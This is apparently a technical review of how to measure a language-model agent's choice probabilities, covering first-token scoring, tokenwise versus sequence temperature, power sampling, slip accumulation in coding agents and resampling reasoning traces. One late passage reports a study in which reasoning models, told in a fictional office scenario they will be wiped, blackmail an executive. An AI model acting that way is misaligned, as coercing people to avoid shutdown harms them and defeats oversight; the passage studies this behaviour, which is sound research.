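These results are several years old and come from tests of which rule finds the right answer. An experimenter studying an agent's behaviour wants to know how often it takes each action, including the wrong ones. Correcting for common phrases is a mistake here, because an agent that samples its commands does write common phrases more often. The correct quantity for each action is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it.

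An incomplete list of strings still bounds that sum. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot change which option comes first if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the listed strings for two actions have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the remaining 10% cannot change their order, but the log-odds could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.85, depending on which action the unlisted strings belong to.

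Rare actions need a much more complete list of strings than common ones. If an action's listed strings have a total probability of 0.1% and the unlisted strings have 2%, the action's true probability could be as high as 2.1%.

### First tokens and written answers

To avoid scoring whole strings, many experimenters label the options A, B, C and so on, then read the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. This works if the model starts its reply with the letter it has chosen. If it starts with "Sure" or "Based on" instead, the experimenter is comparing the small probabilities left for the letters, which may have little to do with the eventual answer.

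In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the model's most likely first letter with the option it chose in its written reply. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which made up about half of the smallest model's replies. Showing the largest model a sample reply of "Answer: C" made C its most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions only asked it to start with a letter.

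Those models are old, but more recent work finds related problems. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, note that the first token can be a valid letter without being the model's choice, as in "A possible answer could be C". They started the model's reply with a phrase like "my answer is:" and read the letter probabilities after it. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, this raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 34% to 72%. An explicit instruction in the prompt raised it to 70%, so the original letter probabilities had probably understated the model's ability. But on a test of moral decisions, the added phrase reduced the older Gemma-7B's accuracy from 78% to 64%.

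Starting the reply for the model also changes what the experimenter measures. An agent that writes freely can open its reply in many ways, and its overall probability of choosing C is the average of its probabilities after each opening, weighted by how likely that opening is. When the experimenter supplies the opening, the measurement gives only the probability of C after that opening.

The first token can also make an agent look more or less random than it is. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on a single first token, yet it solved almost the same share of problems when forced to start with any of the 20 most likely tokens. The base model, before instruction tuning, solved 70% of problems when it started with the most likely token but 55% when it started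 with the twentieth. Near-certainty about the first word of a reply may therefore reflect a habit of phrasing more than certainty about the answer.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of getting an answer from ten open-weight models asked to predict how particular people would respond to political surveys. They presented each question in four layouts, with the options in normal or reversed order and with or without letter labels. The table shows agreement between answers across layouts for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

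| How the answer was obtained | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted to valid options | 0.53 |
| Token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Forced choice inside a fixed template | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classified | 0.76 |

In the token-probability methods, Ahnert and colleagues added together the probabilities of tokens that pointed to the same option, such as "Don" and "Tru" for Donald Trump, so missing spellings alone don't explain the low agreement. They attribute it to biases towards particular options, such as a preference for the letter A. Agreement differed greatly between the forced formats, so forcing a format does not guarantee a stable measurement.

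*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a much closer match. It asked OLMo-7B each survey question 100 times and compared the distribution of its written answers with its log-probabilities. The average distance between them was only 0.034, and the paper concludes that log-probabilities were a reliable proxy in that case. OLMo-7B had performed best on those questions, so the result may not apply to other models. But it shows that the mismatch does not always occur and that an experimenter can check for it.

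### When the measurement is exact

An experimenter can measure an action's probability exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that express it. The list of strings must include variations in capitals, spacing and punctuation if the environment accepts them. Strictly, it must also include different ways of dividing the same string into tokens, since a model could produce "chop" as "ch" and "op" or letter by letter. If the total for all the actions is less than 1, the shortfall is the probability of invalid replies and missing strings. For T other than 1, the experimenter must calculate each string's probability at that temperature before adding, applying the temperature at each token separately.

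The other option is a format that allows only one string per action, such as a single letter. The one-token rule then applies exactly, but only to the agent's behavior in that format. If the agent normally writes freely, the experimenter must also check whether the format changes its choices. The experimenter can do this by sampling free replies to the same prompts at the same temperature, sorting them into actions, and comparing their frequencies with the action probabilities in the restricted format. Repeating the comparison with the letters and the order of the options changed would reveal a preference for a particular letter or position.

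A few samples aren't enough for this check. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculate that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. The chance is that high partly because, when there are only two options, that temperature lowers the option's probability from 10% to about 4%.

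## Tempering each token, each plan or each step

An agent that writes out a plan makes hundreds of token choices. Ordinary decoding uses *tokenwise temperature*, which divides the logits by T at every one of them. An experimenter who wants the agent to choose more randomly among whole plans needs *sequence temperature*, which tempers the probability of the complete string. The two are the same when the agent answers with a single token, such as one letter, but when the output is longer, the agent's more likely first move can depend on which one is used.

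### One normalisation or many

Let P(*y*) be the probability of a string *y* at T = 1. Both kinds of temperature start from P(*y*) raised to the power 1/T, but they divide it by different things:

$$P_{\text{token}}(y)=\frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{seq}}(y)=\frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

*Z*ₜ makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, so it depends on the text so far, *y*₍<ₜ₎. *Z* does the same for the probabilities of all complete strings, so it is a single constant. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions match only if the product of the *Z*ₜ is equal for every string. That would require the model's next-token distributions to be equally concentrated, overall, along every string it could generate.

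Suppose an agent first picks L with probability 0.6 or R with probability 0.4. After L, it picks one of six endings with equal probability, so each complete string that starts with L has probability 0.1. After R, there is only one ending, so that string has probability 0.4.

Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities before renormalization. Tokenwise decoding gives L a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and the alternative 0.4² = 0.16, so it picks L 69% of the time. Sequence tempering gives each of the six L strings a weight of 0.1² = 0.01. Their total is 0.06, while the alternative still has 0.16, so it picks L 27% of the time.

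| Temperature T | Tokenwise: picks L | Sequence: picks L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 27% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) state that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for strings of two tokens. The first row of the table comes close to that limit.

### How the endings affect the first move

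To find the sequence-tempered probability of the next token *v* after some text *h*, add up the tempered probabilities of all strings that begin with *h* and then *v*. Each of these probabilities is a product of three parts: the probability of *h*, the probability of *v* given *h*, and the probability of a continuation *c*, all raised to the power 1/T. The first part is the same for every *v*, so it cancels. The weight on *v* is then

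$$P(v\mid h)^{1/T}\times C(v),\qquad C(v)=\sum_c P(c\mid h,v)^{1/T}$$

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive this factor in *Scalable Power Sampling* and write it as ζ. Without it, the weight is the same as in the tokenwise method. Nothing follows the last token, so there C = 1 for every option and the two methods give the same weights.

If *v* leads to *N* equally likely continuations, C(*v*) = *N*^(1 − 1/T). At T = 0.5, the six endings after L give C = 1/6 and the single ending after R gives C = 1. The factor therefore penalises moves that leave many possibilities open when T is below 1, and favours them when T is above 1. This is why sequence tempering makes L *more* likely as T rises. The same arithmetic let an action with five spellings overtake an action with one.

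The choice between tokenwise and sequence temperature depends on what the six endings represent. If they are six different plans, sequence temperature acts on plans as ordinary temperature acts on single tokens, dividing the T = 1 log-odds between any two complete strings by exactly T. If they are six wordings of the same plan, the agent has only two options, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Tempering those options at T = 0.5 gives 69%, which matches the tokenwise result. Sequence temperature would then penalise L because its plan can be worded in six ways.

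### Why Shih and colleagues called ordinary temperature myopic

In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call the tokenwise method "myopic" because it sharpens each token without regard to what follows. In their example, a model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with a probability of 0.3 each, and gives an irrelevant answer with a probability of 0.1. Someone might lower the temperature only to remove the irrelevant answers, but tokenwise cooling also favours the two "tap" actions over "close door", because their shared first token has a probability of 0.6.

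At T = 0.5, if the irrelevant answers all begin with one other token, the agent taps the door 39% of the time and closes it 20% of the time. An observer might infer that the agent prefers tapping, though it had no such preference at T = 1. Sequence tempering gives each of the three actions a 32% probability.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, so that its ordinary output would approximate sequence tempering at T = 0.95. In training, they gave more weight to text that the original model considered likely, looking eight tokens ahead. They then asked the models to pick the most analogous of four word pairs, in a version of the test where three of the pairs began with the same word. With tokenwise temperature set to zero, the largest GPT-2 improved from 29.0% to 31.7%, which the paper describes as a 10% improvement; that figure is relative to the starting score. The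 smallest GPT-2 fell from 27.5% to 23.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the method helps, but the argument about shared first tokens doesn't depend on it.

### When cooling makes the output more varied

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is zero bits when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin flip. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give a shorter proof of the known result that raising T never lowers the entropy of a single choice. They also give a two-token example in which raising the tokenwise temperature lowers the entropy of the whole string.

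In the example, each token is 0 or 1, and the first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is nearly a coin flip, with a 51% chance of another 1. After a 0, it is almost certainly 0. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, so the near coin flip happens more often. Calculated from the formulas, the entropy falls from 1.55 bits at T = 1 to 1.52 at T = 0.5, then rises to slightly above its starting value at T = 0.1 before falling towards zero.

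That rise is tiny, but the effect can be larger. In the L and R example, the entropy under tokenwise decoding rises from 2.42 bits at T = 2 to 2.52 at T = 1, 2.68 at T = 0.5 and 2.80 at T = 0.2. An experimenter who lowered the temperature within this range to make the agent more predictable would make it less predictable. Under sequence tempering, the entropy falls from 2.75 bits at T = 2 to 0.07 at T = 0.2. The example exaggerates the tokenwise effect because its six endings are exactly tied, and no temperature can break a tie. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real language models behave like this.

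They also point out that the guarantee for single choices applies to each input separately. Suppose an agent picks X 99% of the time on half of its prompts and Y 70% of the time on the other half when T = 1. Its overall share of X is then nearly 65%. At T = 0 it is 50%, because the agent always picks X on the first half and always picks Y on the second. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 therefore makes the choices more random on every prompt, but it also makes the totals look more like a preference for X.

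### Sampling whole strings

Sequence tempering is hard to carry out because Z is a sum over every string the model could write. Methods that approximate sequence tempering are called *power sampling* because they raise a string's probability to a power, usually written α, which is 1/T here.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou and colleagues later used the same main title), avoid computing Z with a procedure from the 1950s called Metropolis–Hastings. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at a low tokenwise temperature. It then picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after that position, and decides whether to keep the new version. It keeps it with probability

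$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\text{new})^{1/T}\;q(\text{old})}{P(\text{old})^{1/T}\;q(\text{new})}\right\}$$

where *q* is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other one. Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The program makes ten such attempts and then moves on to the next block. With enough attempts, the results would follow the sequence-tempered distribution.

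Karan and Du aimed to improve reasoning, not to measure randomness, and set T to 0.25. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The results come from a later comparison in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), which added two faster methods.

| Method | Problems solved | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | 49.8% | 1 |
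| Tokenwise, T = 0.25 | 62.8% | 1.2 |
| Metropolis–Hastings (Karan and Du) | 70.6% | 28 |
| Estimated continuation factor (Ji and colleagues) | 70.8% | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 1.6 |

Karan and Du report that a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on this kind of problem solved 74.0%. Lowering the ordinary temperature alone gave more than half of the improvement from power sampling. Power sampling beat tokenwise sampling by 8 percentage points for the model, 6 for its mathematics-trained counterpart and 3 for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. With 500 problems, a 3-point difference could be due to chance.

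The two faster methods correct tokenwise sampling instead of repeatedly rewriting the text. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor C(*v*) directly. For each of the few most likely next tokens, they generate several trial continuations, compute the probability the model assigns to each, and use those probabilities to adjust the token's weight.

Azizi and colleagues generate many strings in parallel at the tokenwise temperature T. After each token, their program multiplies a string's weight by *Z*ₜ, the sum that tokenwise decoding divided by to normalize the token probabilities. It periodically drops strings with low weights and copies those with high ones. They prove that, among all ways of picking the next token without looking ahead, tokenwise temperature T makes these weights vary least at each step. When T is below 1, *Z*ₜ is small wherever the model is unsure of the next token, so a string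 loses weight at each such point. Tokenwise decoding differs from sequence tempering because it ignores these accumulated weights.

Two later papers suggest that the first sampler often failed to sample from its target distribution. A rewrite can change the opening decision only if it starts at or before that point. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a rewrite that starts at a random token reaches back to a decision at token 20 only 2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore start rewrites where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, and report higher accuracy on mathematics, coding and science tests. The problem is more serious for someone studying choices, because a sampler that seldom revisits the first move would leave the frequency of L near its tokenwise value of 69%, however much it improved the rest of the text.

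The other problem, which Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, is that the earlier program rewrites a text only up to its current length. A rewrite can shorten the text, but no later rewrite can lengthen it again. In a toy example with strings of at most two tokens, this error persists however long the program runs. Their method fixes the maximum length in advance and runs several copies at different sequence temperatures, which exchange texts.

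The benefit of power sampling also varies by task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used Karan and Du's settings with the base model Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding and 9.6% for tokenwise sampling at T = 0.6. On 90 older problems it solved 10.0%, the same as tokenwise sampling and slightly less than greedy decoding. The share of replies with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled to 13%. Each repeat makes the next one easier to predict, so repetitive text can be very probable as a whole, and tempering whole strings can favour it.

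An experimenter who wants sequence-tempered choice probabilities rarely needs any of these samplers. If the plans are few and short, the experimenter can score them like any fixed list of actions, dividing each total log-probability by T before exponentiating. If there are too many to list, the experimenter can sample plans at T = 1 and weight each one by P(*y*)^(1/T − 1). In the L and R example at T = 0.5, the 60% of samples that start with L each get a weight of 0.1 and the other 40% each get 0.4, which gives the correct 27% for L. For long strings, the weights vary so much that a handful of samples would dominate the estimate.

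### Making an agent noisier and making a noisier agent

The same distinction applies to an agent acting in an environment. Raising T on a trained agent makes each choice noisier, but its logits still reflect whatever it learned to expect from later steps when it was less noisy. An agent built to be noisy could account for its own future noise.

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is *entropy-regularised*. At each step the agent receives its reward plus a bonus of τ times the entropy of its choice, measured with natural logarithms. If the actions in some state have values Q(*a*), the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with choice temperature τ, and being in that state is worth

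$$V=\tau\,\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

The value of an earlier action includes V, the value of the state it leads to. The choice temperature therefore affects both how the agent chooses and how it estimates what later states are worth. Dividing the logits by T changes only how it chooses.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 2 or go to a workshop with six buttons, one worth 3 and five worth nothing. With τ = 0.5, the workshop is worth V = 3.01. The log-odds of going there are (3.01 − 2)/0.5 = 2.01, so the agent goes 88% of the time, and once there it presses the good button 99% of the time. An experimenter can multiply the temperature by four either by sampling from this policy at T = 4 or by computing a new policy for τ = 2.

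| Agent | Goes to the workshop | Then presses the good button |
|---|---|---|
| Original, τ = 0.5 | 88% | 99% |
| Original, logits divided by 4 | 62% | 47% |
| New policy for τ = 2, entropy-regularised | 78% | 47% |
| New policy for τ = 2, counting only expected reward | 43% | 47% |

All three noisy agents behave identically in the workshop, because nothing comes after that choice, but they differ at the first step. The perturbed agent's preference for the workshop has shrunk. The entropy-regularised agent expects to earn only 1.42 on average in the workshop, because it will often press the wrong button, but it also expects a bonus of 3.08 for choosing randomly among the six buttons. The agent in the last row gets no such bonus, and its estimate accounts for pressing the wrong button more than half of the time, so it usually takes the sure reward.

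An analyst who saw the original agent and then the one in the last row might conclude that it had stopped liking the workshop, although only its noise had changed, not its rewards. The entropy-regularised version would mislead in the other direction, because it makes a noisy agent seem to prefer places with many buttons. Even in a two-step problem, there are at least three answers to the question of what an agent would do if it were noisier, and the temperature setting gives only the one in the second row.

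In an environment that always responds in the same way, the entropy-regularised agent chooses each complete plan with probability proportional to exp(total reward/τ). At τ = 2, the good button has weight exp(1.5) = 4.48, each of the five useless ones has weight 1, and the sure reward has weight exp(1) = 2.72, so the agent chooses the workshop with probability 9.48/12.20, or 78%, as in the table. Computing a new policy is therefore sequence tempering applied to plans, while dividing the logits at every step is tokenwise tempering.

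The link no longer holds when the environment is random. If a tool works half the time, reweighting complete transcripts by their rewards would also increase the share in which the tool worked, even though the agent can't control that. An experimenter who tempers whole transcripts must therefore temper only what the agent wrote, not the environment's responses. Even then, the resulting policy may not be that of any agent that sensibly accounts for its own randomness when planning.

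### How slips accumulate

A small amount of noise per step adds up over a long task. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Temperature affects this figure much more than it affects any single choice. For example, an agent might face a step with two options and pick the wrong one 1% of the time at T = 1.

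| Temperature T | Slip on one step | At least one slip in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% |
| 2 | 9% | 99% |

Over 50 steps, setting T = 2 turns an agent that usually makes no slips into one that almost always makes at least one, even though the added noise might seem moderate at any single step.

These calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic for a language-model agent because its next prompt contains everything it has done so far. After a mistake, the agent reads both the mistake and the environment's response. It might notice the mistake and repair the damage, or treat the mistake as fact and build on it.

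Suppose that the slip rate is 1% after a good step but 50% after a slip. The chance of at least one slip in 50 steps is still 39%, because the rate stays at 1% until the first slip. But the average number of slips per run nearly doubles, from 0.5 to about 0.96. An analyst who measured the average rate of 1.9% per step and assumed independence would predict slips in 62% of runs. The true figure is lower because the slips are clustered in fewer runs.

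Variation between tasks causes a similar error. If half of the tasks have a slip rate of 2% per step and the other half have none, the average is 1%, but only 32% of runs contain a slip.

A slip also matters only if it changes the outcome. Many wrong commands just return an error message, and the agent tries again. Others, such as deleting the wrong file, can end the task.

### What coding agents did at different temperatures

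*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of run-to-run variation in agents discussed here. It tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where automated tests check the agent's repair. Each model was run with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted the whole set ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten times at 0, for 60,000 attempts in total.

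| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

Gurjar and colleagues' models did best at T = 0 in TextWorld, as every agent would if sampling noise mostly caused slips. DeepSWE-preview shows the opposite pattern, and the effect is large compared with the variation between repeated runs, which has a standard deviation of only 1 to 1.5 points.

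Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. That may be right, but a mismatch between the policy and the temperature may also contribute to the loss at T = 0. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B trained further on coding tasks by reinforcement learning. If its developers trained it on text sampled near T = 1, then setting T = 0 perturbs the policy, much like the second row of the workshop table but with the noise reduced instead of raised. Greedy decoding would then put the agent in situations it had seldom met in training. The results so far can't separate the two explanations, but runs at several temperatures between 0 and 1 would at least show whether the loss is gradual or sudden.

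Devstral-2's results provide little evidence for or against either explanation, because its suggested temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding and lowering it to zero changes few choices.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 for two unnamed models on two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. One model did best at around 0.85 to 1. The other did best at 0.55 and was less sensitive to the setting, but the testers had also restricted its sampling with top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens). They suggest that these limits explain the difference, in which case it is due more to the decoding settings than to the models.

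#### How much of an outcome is luck

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Results still varied at T = 0, where small numerical differences in the hardware and software can change a token. They calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. An experimenter who runs each temperature once could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect.

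An agent's total score can be steady even when chance affects many of its results on individual tasks. With R2E-Gym at T = 1, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so on 37% of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. Most of the variation is therefore between tasks the agent almost always solves and tasks it almost never solves, with a sizeable group in between where the outcome depends on chance.

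Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two attempts at the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at T = 1 and the 56th at T = 0. They argue that these early differences grow into different strategies because each changed token alters the context for every later token.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. Qwen3-32B was asked twice, at T = 0, to change how the web framework Django handles pages of results. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, until the first continued with a phrase about searching for the relevant class and the second with a phrase about checking the source code. In the first attempt, the model then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

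The example is suggestive, but the first token that differs may not be the one that mattered. At T = 1, two samples will soon differ in some harmless word even if they lead to exactly the same actions. The two Django attempts also differed in many later tokens, any of which could have been decisive.

Zhou and colleagues used a better test for mathematical reasoning. They fixed the text up to a chosen token and generated 16 continuations from there, comparing points where the model's uncertainty had just jumped with points where it had not. An experimenter could do the same with an agent by saving its state at a given step, restoring it many times, and comparing how often it succeeds after each of the two wordings.

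Restoring saved states would also separate a slip from its consequences. The experimenter would run the agent at T = 1 up to some step, raise the temperature to 2 for that step alone, and return to T = 1 for the rest of the task. The fall in the success rate would measure the harm done by one noisy step, after any repairs the agent makes. Repeating this at different steps would show where noise does the most harm. If slips at different steps did independent damage, multiplying the T = 1 success rate by the fraction of successes that remain after noise at each step would predict the success rate of an agent that runs at T = 2 throughout. A lower success rate in the full run would mean that slips compound, and a higher one would mean that later slips mostly occur in tasks the agent could no longer complete.

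## Choices made after written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they state a choice. The log-probability of the answer token in such a reply measures how likely the model was to give that answer after that particular reasoning trace. On another run the model would write a different trace, which might make a different answer just as likely. The agent's policy is the average over every trace it could have written:

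$$P(a)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(a\mid z)$$

Here *z* is a trace, P(*z*) is the probability that the model writes *z* in response to the prompt, and P(*a* | *z*) is the probability that it then chooses action *a*.

Suppose an agent picks A with probability 0.99 after 70% of its reasoning traces, and B with probability 0.99 after the other 30%. Within any single trace, the answer token has log-odds of about 4.6 in favour of the option that trace led to. Across all traces, the agent picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, which is log-odds of only 0.83. Log-probabilities from a single trace therefore make the agent's choice look far less random than it is, and 30% of the time they favour the less likely option.

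Raising the temperature of the answer token alone to T = 2 halves the log-odds within each trace, so the probability of each trace's favoured answer drops from 99% to 91%. The agent then picks A about 66% of the time. If it had made the same choice in one token, with log-odds of 0.83, the probability of A would have dropped to 60%. An experimenter who measured 66% and used the one-token rule, multiplying the log-odds by 2, would conclude that the agent picks A 80% of the time at T = 1. Cooling the answer token to T = 0 has even less effect. The agent still picks A only 70% of the time, because the remaining randomness is all in the trace.

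### Resampling from inside a trace

The earlier test of fixing a text up to some point and sampling many continuations can also show where a choice was made. The share of continuations that end in each answer estimates the probability of that choice given the fixed text, averaged over everything the model might write next. Repeating the test with later cutoffs shows when the choice becomes settled.

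In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) started with one GPT-3.5 reply per question, for 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token in each reply, they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 completions after each one. A second model extracted the final answers. The procedure used about a million tokens per question and cost about $2.

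In one reply to a question about an American actress, the model's confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the 34th token, where the model wrote the name Mia Sara in its first reasoning step. After that, almost all the probability was on Mia Sara. In a physics question, the answer stayed uncertain until the model began to write the number. Its working gave 8.9, but the next token was 9 with probability 54% and 8 with probability 29%.

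A statistical test detected at least one such abrupt change in 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, in 27% to 43% of replies to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in none of the replies to a task about tracking coin flips.

The exact probabilities need some caution because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled completion by its own probability. Likelier completions already appear more often in a sample, so this weighting counts their probability twice. If the researchers sampled at T = 1, the result approximates sequence tempering at T = 0.5, which can make the model's choice look less random than it was. Giving the 30 completions equal weight would avoid the problem.

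In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning traces between sentences and studied decisions as well as factual answers. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to offer an interview. They picked eight prompts on which its answers varied, and it answered yes 46% of the time on average. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model answered no 99% of the time, but that sentence had hardly any causal effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified did push the model towards no. An experimenter who looked only at the answer token would find the model nearly certain, even though its answers were close to evenly split overall.

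In another experiment, Macar and colleagues used a fictional office scenario in which an AI system learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. Because models often restate a deleted idea, the researchers also measured the effect on outcomes when the idea never came back. By this measure, sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference, while sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Since every starting trace ended in blackmail, these results are evidence about what mattered within such traces and don't show how often the models choose blackmail.

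Many sentences in a reasoning trace can also each have a small influence on the choice. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept varying numbers of sentences from the start of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they kept more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

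In the largest successor so far, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. They cut each reasoning trace every 16 tokens and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. Traces with similar rises and falls in uncertainty often had different leading answers. Instruction-tuned models settled on an answer earlier than base models and changed their leading answer less often.

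Some of those changes in the leading answer must be sampling noise. If the true probabilities stayed at 60% and 40% throughout, the less likely answer would lead in a sample of 16 continuations about 14% of the time, and the two would tie about another 14%. Such spurious changes are most common when a model's answers are almost equally likely, so they probably exaggerate the difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

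Continuations have to be sampled at the agent's own temperature. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) notes that sampling at lower temperatures understates how undecided a model is. Letting the model keep reasoning also matters. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a forerunner of "Thought Branches", measured a sentence's importance both by resampling the rest of the trace and by forcing an answer. A forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop there, which can differ from the choice it would usually reach. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step in an agent's run can have almost no direct effect on the outcome and still matter a great deal by changing what the agent does next.

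### Why the answer token looks so certain

A model often states its answer in its reasoning trace before giving it as the final answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested how this affects the answer probabilities of models that answer questions about images. They scored each measure of confidence by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

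On a visual mathematics test, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason before answering made its answer probabilities less informative, lowering their score from 0.43 to 0.22. In a version of the model trained to reason, the score was 0.01. Agreement among ten sampled answers became more informative, with its score rising from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it and 0.77 in the reasoning-trained version. Agreement estimates the policy averaged over reasoning traces, so it still reflects the different answers that other traces would have produced.

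Welch and colleagues then took 3,900 replies to general-knowledge questions in which the trace mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. That probability's score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that much of the apparent certainty comes from the answer already appearing in the trace. But their claim that agreement remains reliable is a little too strong. On a pet-breed naming task, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

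If the prompt had settled the choice, every trace would lead to the same answer and averaging over traces would make no difference. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal activity, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Pushing that activity in the opposite direction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models deciding whether to intervene. It found little sign of the decision before reasoning, beyond what the input text predicted, but that sign grew sharply stronger at the end of the trace.

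Averaging can still be necessary even with a very accurate classifier. The classifier could succeed by learning which prompts usually lead to a tool call, while the agent's choice on a particular prompt still varied from run to run. Running the same prompt repeatedly shows whether the choice varies.

### Raising the temperature of the trace

Raising the temperature at which the model samples its reasoning trace can change the share of traces that lead to A, but the share at T = 1 is not enough to predict the size of the change. Suppose 70% of traces lead to A at T = 1 because of a single early token, where the model writes "cheapest" with probability 0.7 and "fastest" with probability 0.3. At T = 2, the share drops to 60%. Now suppose instead that A is the result of a ten-step calculation, that the model gets each step right with probability 0.965, and that any mistake leads to B. The share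 is again 70% at T = 1, but it drops to about 17% at T = 2.

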